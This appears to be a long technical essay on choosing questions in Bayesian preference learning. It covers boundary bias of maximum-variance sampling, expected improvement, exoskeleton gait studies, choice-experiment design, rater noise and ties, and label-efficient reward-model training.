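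*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the search to six settings and six people, with 30 gaits each. Each person then made four more comparisons to test the model. Its predictions were right on all four for four participants, three for another and only one for the last, or 20 out of 24 in total. For a six-dimensional search, this looks much better than the 2007 simulations, but the participants also suggested improvements to individual gaits, which gives more information than a choice between two. The test was also easier, since a model can predict a few comparisons correctly without having found the best gait.

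Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, wanted to understand why people prefer certain gaits, so they tried to learn the valuation over the whole space. They argue that finding the best gait and learning the whole valuation require different ways of choosing queries, and that the earlier searches could not describe preferences far from the best gait. Their method selects the gait whose result should provide the most information, but it learns less detail near the optimum.

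Li and colleagues make one large exception to learning the whole valuation. They discard any gait whose predicted valuation, adjusted for its uncertainty, is below a threshold. Some gaits feel so unsafe or uncomfortable that a person never wants to repeat them, and a rule that selects gaits only for information would keep returning to them. An ugly surface takes the artist only a few seconds to view, but a person in an exoskeleton has to walk in the bad gait. In simulations, this method predicted preferences among the remaining gaits about as well as sampling everywhere.

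Three people without disabilities tried the method on a set of 1,750 possible gaits. Each walked in 30 gaits chosen to be informative and then in ten more that tested the model. They rated every gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good and could also say whether they preferred it to the previous one. Most predicted ratings in the test were within one category of the actual rating. This is a weak result, because the researchers left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad, and ratings chosen at random from the four categories would then fall within one category of the prediction about two times in three.

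The map was the more useful result. All three participants strongly disliked gaits with the smallest pelvic movements, but they disagreed about the length and duration of steps. The two who had used the exoskeleton before cared most about step duration and sideways pelvic movement, while the third, a beginner, reacted mainly to forward pelvic tilt. A search for each person's best gait would have produced three good gaits but little evidence about why they differed. With only three participants, these patterns are only suggestive, and Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require tests with paralysed patients.

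### How much the goal decides

In extreme cases, the goal determines which rule to use, because expected improvement can't map an audiogram and maximum variance won't find a target image quickly if the person has to wait for the rule to pick it. In other cases, the number of queries matters as much as the goal. Expected improvement gave better overall predictions than maximum variance after 65 waves of the shooting game but worse ones after 280. Focusing early on promising settings apparently did little harm to the overall fit, perhaps because it avoided settings with extreme and noisy results. The number of sliders matters too, since 50 queries were too few for expected improvement to find the peak in six dimensions, even though it is designed to find peaks.

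For the artist, who has a handful of sliders and a few dozen clicks, the evidence favours expected improvement, and probably would even if he also had some interest in learning his other preferences. The case for maximum variance applies to larger budgets and to uses where every region matters, but it is mostly theoretical so far because studies with people usually tested only one selection rule. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), for example, compared several forms of question but used expected improvement to choose the items in all of them.

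A better test would let each rule choose 50 queries for the same people and then measure both results. Participants would compare the two predicted favourites and answer a set of random pairs to check the models' predictions. For the random pairs, researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers for each rule to distinguish a model that predicts 80% of choices from one that predicts 75%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting clicks until someone finds a target takes far fewer answers, which may be one reason the best-known comparison with people measured only that.

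## Why the most uncertain points lie at the edges

In the 2007 user study, maximum variance needed about as many clicks as a Latin hypercube. Brochu and colleagues suspect that maximum variance tends to pick images from the corners of the slider space, which provide little information about the other images, whereas a Latin hypercube fills the space. They do not report how many queries fell in the corners. Later work has confirmed the tendency, and its cause can be seen with just two sliders.

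### From the centre to the corners

Let gloss and brightness each run from 0 to 1, and let the kernel be exp(−2r²), where r is the distance between two settings. (In the earlier notation, θ is one half.) Suppose the artist could give the surface at the centre of the square an exact score. The variance everywhere else is then

s² = 1 − exp(−4r²)

An edge midpoint has r² = 1/4, so its variance is 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.632. A corner has r² = 1/2, so its variance is 1 − e⁻² = 0.865. Variance rises with distance from the data, and the corners of the square are furthest from the centre, so the rule queries a corner next.

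An exact score at the first corner leaves the variance at the two neighbouring corners at 0.865 and lowers it at the opposite corner only to 0.849, so the rule picks the other three corners next. The highest variance is then 0.27, at the edge midpoints, and the rule picks all four of those too. The ninth query after the centre is the first to fall inside the square. If the artist's scores are exact, their values don't affect these choices, so someone who loves chrome and someone who hates it would see the same eight surfaces.

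A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so six sliders give 64, which is more than a budget of 50 queries with one new item each can cover. Corners also stay uncertain until they are scored. Even after exact scores for the centre and 63 of the corners, the last corner would still have a variance of 0.89, while the centre of a face has at most 0.63 from the start.

The version of the rule that picks whole pairs selects corners even sooner. Before the rater has given any answers, the variance of the difference between two items is 2 − 2k, which is 1.73 for neighbouring corners and 1.96 for opposite ones. The first query therefore compares opposite corners, such as the glossiest, brightest surface and the dullest, darkest one.

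A shorter kernel range doesn't remove the effect. If θ is small, the variance is close to 1 almost everywhere and only slightly higher at the corners, but the rule picks the maximum however small the difference. In *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) tested four kernel ranges in two, three, four and six dimensions, with 50 random observations each time. The average variance hardly differed between the edge and the interior, yet in every setting the point with the highest variance was usually near the boundary.

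### Evenly spread in the end

The centre and the eight queries after it form a regular three-by-three grid, and the first five of these points are the maximin design for a square. The rule therefore spreads these queries evenly, and numerical analysts, who study it for noise-free measurements under the name *P-greedy*, have proved that it continues to do so. In *A novel class of stabilized greedy kernel approximation algorithms* (2019), Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk prove that after N queries the largest gap (the distance from the worst-covered point to its nearest query) and the distance between the two closest queries are both proportional to N^(−1/d), up to constant factors. No set of N points can shrink the largest gap at a faster rate. *Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* (2016) had already proved nearly this rate for the largest gap.

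The proof covers kernels of limited smoothness. For the Gaussian kernel in the example above, Wenzel and colleagues prove only that the highest variance shrinks quickly. The larger problem for an artist is that halving the largest gap takes about four times as many queries with two sliders and 64 times as many with six.

An evenly spread design can still have most of its points on the boundary. In six dimensions, a grid with three levels per slider has 729 points, and 728 of them are on the boundary. With ten levels, the grid has a million points, and 74% are still on the boundary. A theorem about large N is therefore of little use to someone with only 50 clicks.

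### What a query at the edge is worth

An item in the middle of the space has similar items on every side. At an edge, half of that neighbourhood lies outside the permitted range. At a corner, only 1/2^d of it lies inside, where d is the number of sliders, so a quarter remains with two sliders and 1/64 with six. Few observations can fall close to a corner, so its variance stays high. A query there also reduces the variance of few other items, because few are nearby.

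The second effect can be calculated. If c(u, x) is the model's current covariance between items u and x, a measurement at x with noise variance σ² lowers the average variance over the space by

average over u of c(u, x)² / (s²(x) + σ²)

With exact scores and the same kernel as before, a first query at the centre of the square removes 56% of the total variance, compared with 33% at an edge midpoint and 19% at a corner. With six sliders, a first query removes 17% at the centre and 0.7% at a corner. The table describes the square after the centre has been scored, when the average variance is 0.44.

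| Next query | Its own variance | Drop in the average variance |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.865 | 0.088 |
| Edge midpoint | 0.632 | 0.110 |
| Halfway from the centre to an edge midpoint | 0.221 | 0.134 |

The order reverses when the points are ranked by how much the model learns about the whole square from a query at each. The last point has about a quarter of the corner's variance, but the model learns 50% more from a query there than from one at the corner. So the second half of the suspicion is also right, at least for a smooth valuation and exact scores.

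*Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad, 2026) measures how strongly maximum variance favours the boundary. In two dimensions, maximum variance placed 56 to 58% of its queries within 0.05 of an edge, and in three dimensions it placed 84 to 99% within 0.05 of a face. A Sobol design, which ignores the model, placed 20% of its queries in that region in two dimensions and 27% in three, close to the region's share of the volume in each case.

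Jarl and colleagues also tested whether the boundary does any harm by using the surface of a sphere, which has no edges. There, maximum variance rebuilt an unknown function about as well as always picking the point furthest from all earlier ones. Sobol points did 9 to 35% worse than this furthest-point rule. But on four test functions in a square or cube, maximum variance did worse than Sobol points by 2 to 13 percentage points. On two other functions, its error grew as data were added. Jarl and colleagues measured error by predicting each point from its nearest observation, which favors designs that cover the volume evenly, but they report that the main results hold when a Gaussian process makes the predictions.

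### When the edge is the right place to ask

Suppose the valuation is a straight line on a slider from −1 to 1, and the artist gives numerical scores with noise variance σ². The estimated slope then has variance

σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the settings shown. If half of the n scores are for each end, the sum is n and the variance is σ²/n. If the settings are evenly spaced and numerous, the sum is n/3 and the variance is 3σ²/n. Asking only about the two ends therefore gives the slope a third of the variance that even spacing gives. (With ten scores, the ratio is 0.41.) A long lever makes the slope easier to measure, and no interior point improves on the ends.

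Rating just the two ends works only because the score changes with gloss in a straight line. If the artist likes medium gloss best and dislikes both extremes equally, a line fitted to the scores at the two ends would have a slope of about zero, and repeating those ratings would not reveal the peak between them.

Expected improvement is also highest on the boundary if the model is linear. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves this for any rule that increases with both the predicted mean and the variance. In the simplest case, the linear function is zero at the centre of the space, so moving outward multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. If the mean is positive, this raises the score. If it is negative, the point on the opposite side of the centre has the same uncertainty and a higher mean. An interior point therefore can't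 be the best choice, and at least one slider ends up at its limit.

When the rater chooses between two options instead of scoring them, the pair farthest apart isn't always the most informative. If the valuation rises by b per unit of the slider, a comparison gives the most information about b when the favoured option wins about 92% of the time, as the calculation for D-optimal designs showed. If b is 1, the two ends of the slider differ in valuation by 2, the better one wins 88% of comparisons, and no closer pair is more informative. If b is 5, the better end wins 99.995% of the time and the information is only 0.0002. A pair 0.48 apart on the slider gives 0.018, nearly a hundred times as much. So when the artist has strong feelings about gloss, asking him to choose between the two extremes gives almost no information about how strong they are.

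Searching the edges is also right if the rater's favourite is there. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, built test functions with several dips of the same shape, one near a corner, one near a face and one in the interior, and changed only which was deepest. The search minimised the predicted mean minus four standard deviations, so uncertainty strongly influenced each choice. In three dimensions, corners make up 2.5% of the volume but received 60% of the first five queries after the initial ones. The interior makes up 35% of the volume and received 2% of those queries.

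When the deepest dip was near a corner, this search reached it in 83% of runs, compared with 17 to 33% for three versions that corrected the preference for edges. When the deepest dip was in the interior, this search reached it in 19% of runs, compared with 50 to 69% for the corrected versions. Whoever runs the uncorrected search is therefore betting, usually without having chosen to, that the favourite lies near a corner. That is reasonable for some sliders, since an artist may well want a completely matte surface, but he is unlikely to want every slider at its limit.

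### Scoring a query by what it says about the rest

One remedy is to judge a query by what it reveals about the items that the rater has not seen. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, do this for sensors that measure temperature or rainfall. They observe that placing each sensor where the variance is highest puts many along the border of the area, where a sensor "wastes" part of its information on the outside. They instead maximise the *mutual information* between the places with a sensor and the places without one. The next sensor goes to the place y with the highest value of

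s²(y, given the places chosen so far) / s²(y, given all the other unchosen places)

The numerator is the ordinary variance. The denominator is the variance that would remain at y if every other unchosen place were known. It is small for a place that can be predicted well from its neighbours, and for the same reason such a place helps to predict them.

In one example, the settings form a square grid. Neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step in either direction. Before the first query, every setting has a variance of 1, so the variance rule has no preference. If all the other settings were known, the remaining variance would be 0.36 in the interior, 0.45 on an edge and 0.56 at a corner. Dividing 1 by these values gives scores of 2.8, 2.2 and 1.8, so the new rule picks an interior setting first.

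Choosing places one at a time in this way gives at least 63% of the mutual information of the best possible set, apart from a small error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer. Maximum variance has the same 63% guarantee for information about the function as a whole, so the guarantees don't show which rule predicts better. On temperatures in a laboratory with 46 working sensors, choosing by mutual information gave better predictions for the unmeasured places than maximum variance in almost all comparisons. On rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon, maximum variance often needed several more sensors to reach the same accuracy.

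This remedy suits an artist less well than a laboratory. In 1992 Caselton and colleagues objected that mutual information needs an accurate model of the whole space, while the variance rule needs one only at the chosen places. Krause and colleagues reply that good models are now available, but they fitted theirs to several days of temperature readings and decades of rainfall records. An artist's few dozen clicks are too few to fit such a model. Computing time is also an obstacle, because in the basic method it grows with the fourth power of the number of candidate places. Six sliders with ten levels each make a million candidates, so the software would have to ignore weak correlations, as Krause and colleagues do in a faster version.

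Guestrin, Krause and Singh published an earlier version of this work in 2005 under the same title. Brochu and colleagues cite it as an example of research that tries to learn the entire function, but they did not include its rule in their comparison.

A simpler remedy is to choose the query that most lowers the average variance, calculated with the formula used for the table. Cohn proposed this criterion in 1994. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) lists it as "Active Learning Cohn" and the plain variance rule as "Active Learning MacKay". Krause and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Seo and colleagues as some evidence that Cohn's criterion improves Gaussian process predictions. The 2007 paper cites the same study as a source for maximum variance.

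Bånkestad and colleagues recorded the locations of queries chosen by average variance reduction and by expected predictive information gain, which scores a query by how much its answer reveals about other items. In two dimensions, average variance reduction placed 15% of its queries within 0.05 of an edge, about the share of the space that lies there. In three or more dimensions, it placed almost none near a face. Predictive information gain placed almost none near the boundary, regardless of the number of dimensions. Both criteria therefore favor a shell some way inside the boundary, and an artist whose ideal is completely matte, which lies on the boundary, would rarely see anything close to it.

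In tests by Jarl and colleagues, both methods did consistently better than picking the furthest point when rebuilding a function from numerical measurements. The record with human choices is poor, since reducing the average variance came last in Zook and colleagues' experiment on ship controls.

### Correcting the variance, or the list of candidates

Other remedies keep the variance rule but change its inputs. Jarl and colleagues calculate the average variance at each position under an evenly spread design of the same size. They then scale down the variance near the boundary in proportion to how far this average exceeds its value at the centre. The correction needs no answers from the rater, so the software can prepare it in advance, and it takes a hundred to a thousand times less computation per query than the two average-based criteria. It improved on picking the furthest point in all 18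 of their tests, in two to six dimensions.

Bånkestad and colleagues tried to correct the bias by extending the kernel with mirror images across every face, so that a point at the edge has correlated neighbours on both sides. This removed only 7% of the excess boundary queries in two dimensions and 28% in six. They take this reduction as confirmation that the missing neighbours cause the bias, and think the effect was small because a reflection adds no new data. The simplest reason most of the bias remains is that a corner is still the point furthest from the centre after any amount of mirroring.

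The last remedy is to have the software choose only among surfaces that exist or that a designer has judged plausible, so that it can't show the rater a setting nobody would use. Such a pool contains few corners unless people use extreme settings. If the items are spread evenly and a corner means a setting within 0.1 of either end of every slider, 4% of the items are in a corner with two sliders, and fewer than one in ten thousand with six. Maximum variance beat random selection in the playtesting study by Zook and colleagues, which used a pool of this kind, but they ran no version without the pool, so how much the pool contributed is unknown.

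Choosing from a fixed pool of candidates limits how extreme the examples can be, but the maximum-variance rule will still favour the oddest items in the pool. With a catalogue of materials, the artist may see one strange surface after another. Someone also has to assemble the pool, and if it is too narrow, it will leave out the surface the artist had in mind.

### Expected improvement starts at the edges too

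Expected improvement and maximum variance choose nearly the same items at the start of a search, so expected improvement should begin in the corners too. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) observed this in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* They drew a function at random on a grid with 11 levels in each of three dimensions and gave the model the correct kernel, so a poor fit could not be the cause. Starting from a single random point, expected improvement chose one corner after another before it moved to interior points, although the best point was well inside the grid.

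They then varied the number of random starting points and averaged over 100,000 runs for each. With one starting point, the search took about 94 evaluations in total to find the best item. With 16 it took 76, and with 35 it took 81. The scattered points lower the variance everywhere, including at the corners, so the search no longer has to visit each corner to reduce it. Starting with too many points is less wasteful than starting with too few, because each extra point wastes only one evaluation, while a bad start can make the search waste evaluations on all the corners.

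On a second problem, with four dimensions, the best number of starting points was only about three out of 17 to 21 evaluations. On both problems, the best start used roughly a fifth of the evaluations or less, within the quarter that Box's rule of thumb allows. On the second problem, a Latin hypercube or Sobol start saved another one and a half to two evaluations compared with a random start.

Thompson sampling took about the same total number of evaluations regardless of the number of starting points, but it needed more evaluations overall. The peak of a randomly drawn valuation is usually in the interior, so the method doesn't query the corners one after another. Planning two queries ahead also reduced the extra evaluations needed when there were few starting points, since such a rule can account for how a corner query affects later progress.

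The two rules choose different points once the observed answers begin to affect the choice. Bånkestad and colleagues tested the upper confidence bound, which adds twice the standard deviation to the mean, on a function that is flat except in one quarter of a square. After five evenly spread observations, 48% of its next queries fell within 0.05 of an edge. The share fell to 40% after ten observations and 15% after 25, which is close to the share of the square's area that lies within that distance of an edge. Maximum variance chose a point near the edge every time, even after 25 observations. Expected improvement also uses the predicted mean, so its preference for edges should fade in a similar way, though they did not test it.

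Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*, speed up the process by adding artificial observations at the edges. Whenever the search proposes a point within 1% of the boundary, the software adds an observation that the function gets worse towards that edge, then chooses again without evaluating the proposed point. For the artist, this would mean assuming that he dislikes extremes until there is reason to think otherwise.

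The method matched or beat the standard search on 100 random functions in three dimensions whose best point lay inside the boundary. It did slightly worse when the best point lay exactly on the boundary. An adaptive version, which drops the artificial observation if the search keeps returning to the same spot, avoided that loss. Siivola and colleagues write that the method works with any selection rule, but they tested it only with a confidence bound. For expected improvement, the better evidence of a problem comes from Cheon and colleagues, who recorded the search visiting one corner after another.

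### How much the corners explain

In the user study, the software could show only 38 measured materials. By the estimate above, a pool of that size would contain one or two corner settings if there were two sliders, and almost certainly none if there were six. Maximum variance can't have picked corners that were missing from the pool, although it may have preferred unusual materials. The way the trials ended is enough to explain the result without geometry, because the target image appeared only when the rule happened to choose it.

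The suspicion is more plausible in the simulations, which offered every setting, including the corners. In the six-slider function, the best corner falls 7.2 short of the peak, the same as an average random point, and the average corner falls 9.1 short. Queries at the corners therefore revealed little about the area around the peak, and there were more corners than queries. With two sliders, however, the rule would finish with the four corners after a few queries, so they can hardly explain why it was still behind after 50. Expected improvement would have started in much the same corners, but it had the advantage of being able to leave them as soon as the answers showed that they were poor.

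## How the choice of question affects the person's answer

In the choice model, the rater's noise, σ, is the same on every question. If that is right, how often he picks the better item depends only on how much better it is, so a rule that sets the gap between the options also sets the error rate. The table applies the probit formula to four gaps. Its last column is the gap times the chance of a wrong answer, which is the artist's average loss if he keeps the winner of a single comparison.

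| Gap in valuation | Better item wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 0.18σ |
| √2σ | 84% | 0.22σ |
| 2√2σ | 98% | 0.06σ |

The loss peaks at 0.24σ, when the gap is about one σ. Raters make more mistakes on closer pairs, but those mistakes are smaller, so near-ties do little harm when the goal is to find one good surface. They matter more when every pair has to be in the right order.

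Entropy sampling picks pairs with a predicted 50:50 answer. Early on, the prediction is often 50:50 only because the model has little data, and the rater may find the question easy. Once the model is accurate, a 50:50 prediction means the rater finds the two items almost equally good. Expected improvement also moves towards close choices, because late in a search the only surfaces likely to beat the best one so far are also good and usually similar to it. The artist starts by choosing between chrome and matte and ends up choosing between two almost identical mattes. Maximum variance keeps choosing unusual items. Most people could choose at once between the glossiest, brightest surface and the dullest, darkest one, but the answer helps little if the artist wants neither.

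The rater may also have no settled opinion about two unfamiliar surfaces, which a constant σ can't represent. Suppose σ is 1 for similar items and 2 for items that differ in every respect. At a gap of 2, he picks the better item 92% of the time in a similar pair and 76% in a dissimilar one. Software that uses σ = 1 for every pair would estimate a gap of 1 from the 76%, half the true size.

### Efficient designs and less consistent answers

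Market researchers have studied whether the noise in people's answers depends on the question. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in attributes such as price and delivery time. A statistically efficient design estimates the weights of these attributes as precisely as possible, assuming the noise is the same for every question. As in the D-optimal designs for reward models, the information from each pair depends on its squared attribute differences. Without prior estimates of the weights, the most efficient pairs therefore tend to differ in every attribute, so the respondent has to weigh all the attributes at once.

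*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments that varied the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient, regardless of the number of attributes, and the effect remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences in taste. According to a University of Chicago press release, *Too many choices can spoil the research* (2008), the products were pizzas and holidays, and the researchers attribute the inconsistency to the extra thought each answer requires.

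For a near-even pair, the information in an answer is proportional to 1/σ², where 1/σ measures the person's consistency. A design that is twice as informative at equal consistency therefore loses its whole advantage if consistency falls by 29%.

Changes of that size do occur. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, made questions easier by giving both options the same level on some attributes. This overlap reduced the dropout rate by 30% and raised consistency by 30%. Overlap and colour coding together reduced the dropout rate by 40 to 50% and raised consistency by more than 60%. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, by the same researchers, reports that people considered three of the five attributes with either aid alone and four with both.

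If two of the five attributes match in every pair, the pairs provide on average 60% as much information about each weight as they would if all five differed. A 30% rise in consistency multiplies that information by 1.3², or 1.69, which almost exactly makes up the loss. With a 60% rise, the easier design provides about 50% more information than the harder one. Easier questions therefore need not be less informative, although these figures assume near-even pairs and that Jonker and colleagues' measure of consistency corresponds to 1/σ.

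Some people respond to a hard question with a shortcut, such as always choosing the cheaper option. Software can't detect this as noise, because someone who looks only at price answers consistently. Its estimates will instead show that the other attributes don't matter to him. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* found that efficient designs made such shortcuts more likely, especially among people who could not read. It also found that the efficient design lost its statistical advantage when the weights assumed in building it were too far from people's actual weights, and that an orthogonal design, which varies the attributes independently of one another, then did better. An adaptive rule runs a similar risk at the start of a search, when it relies on poor estimates.

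### Do balanced questions make people think harder?

Several marketing researchers have suggested that people find close pairs more interesting, take longer over them and so make fewer errors. The choice model leaves out this possible benefit. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, looked for it in adaptive conjoint analysis, a commercial method in which people see pairs of products with estimated values as nearly equal as possible and report how strongly they prefer one to the other.

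The product was a laptop bag with nine optional features and two possible prices. 88 people answered a fixed orthogonal set of questions, and 80 answered questions that the program had balanced for them. The response error was 16% larger for the balanced questions, a difference significant at the 1% level. If the balanced questions made people think harder, it wasn't enough to reduce their errors.

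These respondents rated the strength of their preference, but balance is easier to justify when people simply choose. If every rated pair is a predicted tie, the ratings show how features trade off but reveal little about the overall size of the weights. Hauser and Toubia estimate that balancing rated questions reduced efficiency by 26.5%. For choices, they cite work by Huber and Zwerina in which making pairs more balanced raised efficiency by 33%, although that calculation doesn't allow for people becoming less consistent. Hauser and Toubia also prove that for choices between two options, the best questions become more balanced as the rater becomes more accurate, so a careless rater should get pairs with wider gaps.

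Adaptive balancing also biased the estimates. When a program searches many possible pairs for the smallest predicted gap, it tends to find pairs whose gap it has underestimated. The answers are then larger than predicted and push the estimated weights up. In a simulation with 1,000 identical respondents and true weights from 10 to 100, the estimate of the smallest weight was 18% too high and that of the largest was 12% too high. When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new response errors, the bias disappeared, which confirms that it came from choosing questions based on earlier errors.

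*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* shows that a Bayesian analysis can ignore how the questions were chosen. The rule chooses each question based on answers already in the data, so its choice adds no information about the rater. The Gaussian process therefore needs no correction for adaptive selection, provided that the software keeps every answer the rule used and that the noise model is right. The noise model is wrong if people become less consistent on the questions the rule tends to choose.

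### Questions chosen to be easy

Suppose a household robot needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. To cut the range in half, it could show him 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, but he couldn't tell them apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example against volume removal, a rule that tries to eliminate as many wrong hypotheses as possible. With two options, its score works out as

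2p̄(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the average predicted probability that the rater picks the first option. This ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the predicted answer, so two identical movements get the highest possible score. Mutual information gives them a score of zero and favours questions that the model can't predict but the rater can answer confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing questions, mutual information and volume removal, with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people and a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. On a seven-point scale, people rated the mutual information questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They were more often unable to tell the two options apart with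 volume removal, but this difference was significant only in the simulations.

After the simulations, participants saw two movements, each optimised for the model learned with one of the rules. They preferred the mutual-information movement (p < 0.05), so the easier questions had also produced a better model from the same number of answers. This is direct evidence from people against selecting near-ties by entropy. It doesn't show that mutual information beats expected improvement or a space-filling design, because the study with people included neither. With simulated raters, random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than mutual information. The participants had ranked the features beforehand, to encourage consistent answers, so they may have had clearer preferences than an artist who is still undecided.

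"Easy" here means that the model predicts a large gap between the options, in either direction. It doesn't account for the effort of weighing five attributes at once, which was the problem with the pizzas and holidays. Bıyık and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from each question's information. One version of the penalty favours pairs that differ much more in one feature than in any other, much like the overlapping options of Jonker and colleagues. The software stops when no question's information exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop, because later questions can't be expected to provide more information than the best one available now. Researchers have tested overlapping options with people, but they have tested this penalty and stopping rule only with simulated raters.

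### Letting the rater say that there is no difference

A rater who has to choose between two equally good surfaces will produce a preference that he doesn't have. To avoid this, the software can offer an "about equal" button and build a minimum perceptible difference, δ, into the choice model. Bıyık and colleagues use

P(r preferred to c) = 1 / (1 + exp[δ − (f(r) − f(c))])

with the same formula for c and the remaining probability for "about equal". At δ = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model. At δ = 1, the rater presses the button 46% of the time when the items are equally good and 10% of the time when their valuations differ by 3. The answer is informative, because it is evidence that the gap is small. In simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers and helped the software learn faster. The participants in the user study, however, had to choose one option or the other.

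Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) did include an "I don't know" option in all six interfaces they tested in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022. Each of the 360 participants used one interface to adjust either summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs, with 30 people for each combination. Some rated one or several items with sliders. Others compared two items or ranked several, with or without ties, and one interface also let them show how far apart the ranks were. The first four rounds used a Sobol design, after which expected improvement chose the items for the rating interfaces and a version of qEUBO chose them for the others.

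People who rated one item at a time needed more rounds than people who compared pairs. They also took longer per item. In the text task, comparing two items took about as long as rating one. Among people who ranked summaries, those who could not declare a tie chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could, according to the fitted model. This suggests that some of them chose it to report a tie, so treating those answers as missing information would be a mistake.

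Ou and colleagues recommend rankings that also show distances, because participants using them expressed more ties and answered "I don't know" less often. But each round took longer than with pairs, and satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly. For an artist who wants to answer quickly, pairs with a tie button are still a reasonable choice.

The study can't show whether ties improve the search, because the software discarded them along with the "I don't know" answers. This is a particular problem late in a search, when near-ties are common. Discarding a tie leaves the model unchanged, so a rule with no random element would select the same pair again unless the software prevented repeats. People have used the tie button, but neither study had them use it with a rule that learns from ties.

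### Fatigue, drift and the order of questions

The model uses a fixed valuation throughout the session, but a person's valuation may change. Ou and colleagues point out that people can revise their aim during a search, and that earlier items can become anchors for judging later ones. An artist might prefer A to B, then B to C, then C to A. The software treats the contradiction as random error, but he may have discovered between comparisons that he cares more about brightness than he thought.

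The effects of tiredness are hard to separate from those of the selection rule. Expected improvement tends to move from easy pairs to close ones, so the error rate can rise towards the end even if the rater stays alert. One check is to repeat a few early pairs later in the session. A rater with constant noise gives the same answer twice 64% of the time if the better item leads by one σ, and 97% of the time if it leads by three σ. Lower agreement late in the session would point to fatigue, while consistent reversals would point to a change of mind.

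People can also improve with practice. Jonker and colleagues report that overlapping attributes avoided learning effects in the first few questions. Without this overlap, early answers may be less reliable, which is a problem for an adaptive rule because they influence every later query. Waiting for the next question is another burden. Biyik and colleagues mention that participants in an earlier robotics study raised concerns about the speed of a system that calculated one query at a time. Preparing questions in batches shortens the wait, but the software then chooses some questions before it has the answers to others.

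The set of questions can change people's answers. In *Modelling the Choices of Single Individuals* (2008), Louviere and colleagues warn that someone who sees more high prices may appear more sensitive to price. They call such effects common and describe them as a risk of all methods that give each person different questions. By the same reasoning, an artist who has just seen eight extreme surfaces might find an ordinary one more attractive than he would have at the start. A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove this problem, because the questions affect the answers themselves as well as which answers the software has.

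Repeating every question is an inefficient way to reduce errors. If the software asks three times and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 24% falls to about 15%, but one of 45% falls only to 43%. Repetition helps least with near-ties, where mistakes are most common, and those mistakes matter little in a search for one good surface. A few repeats are useful for estimating σ, but most of the artist's clicks are better used on new pairs. None of these experiments with people compared repeating questions with asking new ones for the same number of clicks.

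### When raters disagree

The artist has only himself to satisfy, but developers of language models usually combine answers from many people. Liu, Shi and Sun note that these answers are subjective and vary between annotators, while the standard model makes every choice depend on a single difference in reward. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a formal reply and 40% always prefer a casual one. Although every rater is certain, their combined answers look like those of one rater who sees a difference in reward of only 0.36σ.

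Asking each person the same question more than once can distinguish an uncertain rater from a divided group. A single uncertain rater with that gap would give the same answer twice 52% of the time, whereas each person in the divided group would always repeat their answer. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the split but doesn't remove it. A mutual-information rule that assumes one shared valuation may stop asking about the pair, because it treats the disagreement as *aleatoric*. A model with a separate valuation for each person or group could learn who prefers which reply, but it would need more answers.

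If raters agree about what is good but differ in care, the software can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. For a near-tie, the information in an answer is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the rater's noise level, so one answer from a rater with half the usual noise is as informative as four from an ordinary rater. With noise levels of 0.5 and 1, the careful rater picks the better item 92% of the time at a gap of 1, and the ordinary rater 76%. At a gap of 3, both are right at least 98% of the time. Close pairs should therefore go to the careful rater and easy ones to whoever is cheapest. The software has to estimate each rater's σ, for instance from repeated pairs, without treating unusual taste as carelessness. None of these studies with people tested such a rule.

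## Labels saved when only a reward model is trained

Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take one person more than four years of full-time work. The simplest way to save some of that time is to leave the language model unchanged and let a rule choose which of its pairs people label. The candidates then come from the same source under every rule. None of the studies below tests expected improvement. The most similar rule they test is double Thompson sampling, because it also looks for the best response. They test maximum variance under several names and use random choice instead of a space-filling design.

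### An early success, then a failure with human labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues tried selective labelling on simulated robots and Atari games. They trained an ensemble of reward models and requested labels for the pairs on which the models disagreed most. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks, but the results varied widely from one to another.

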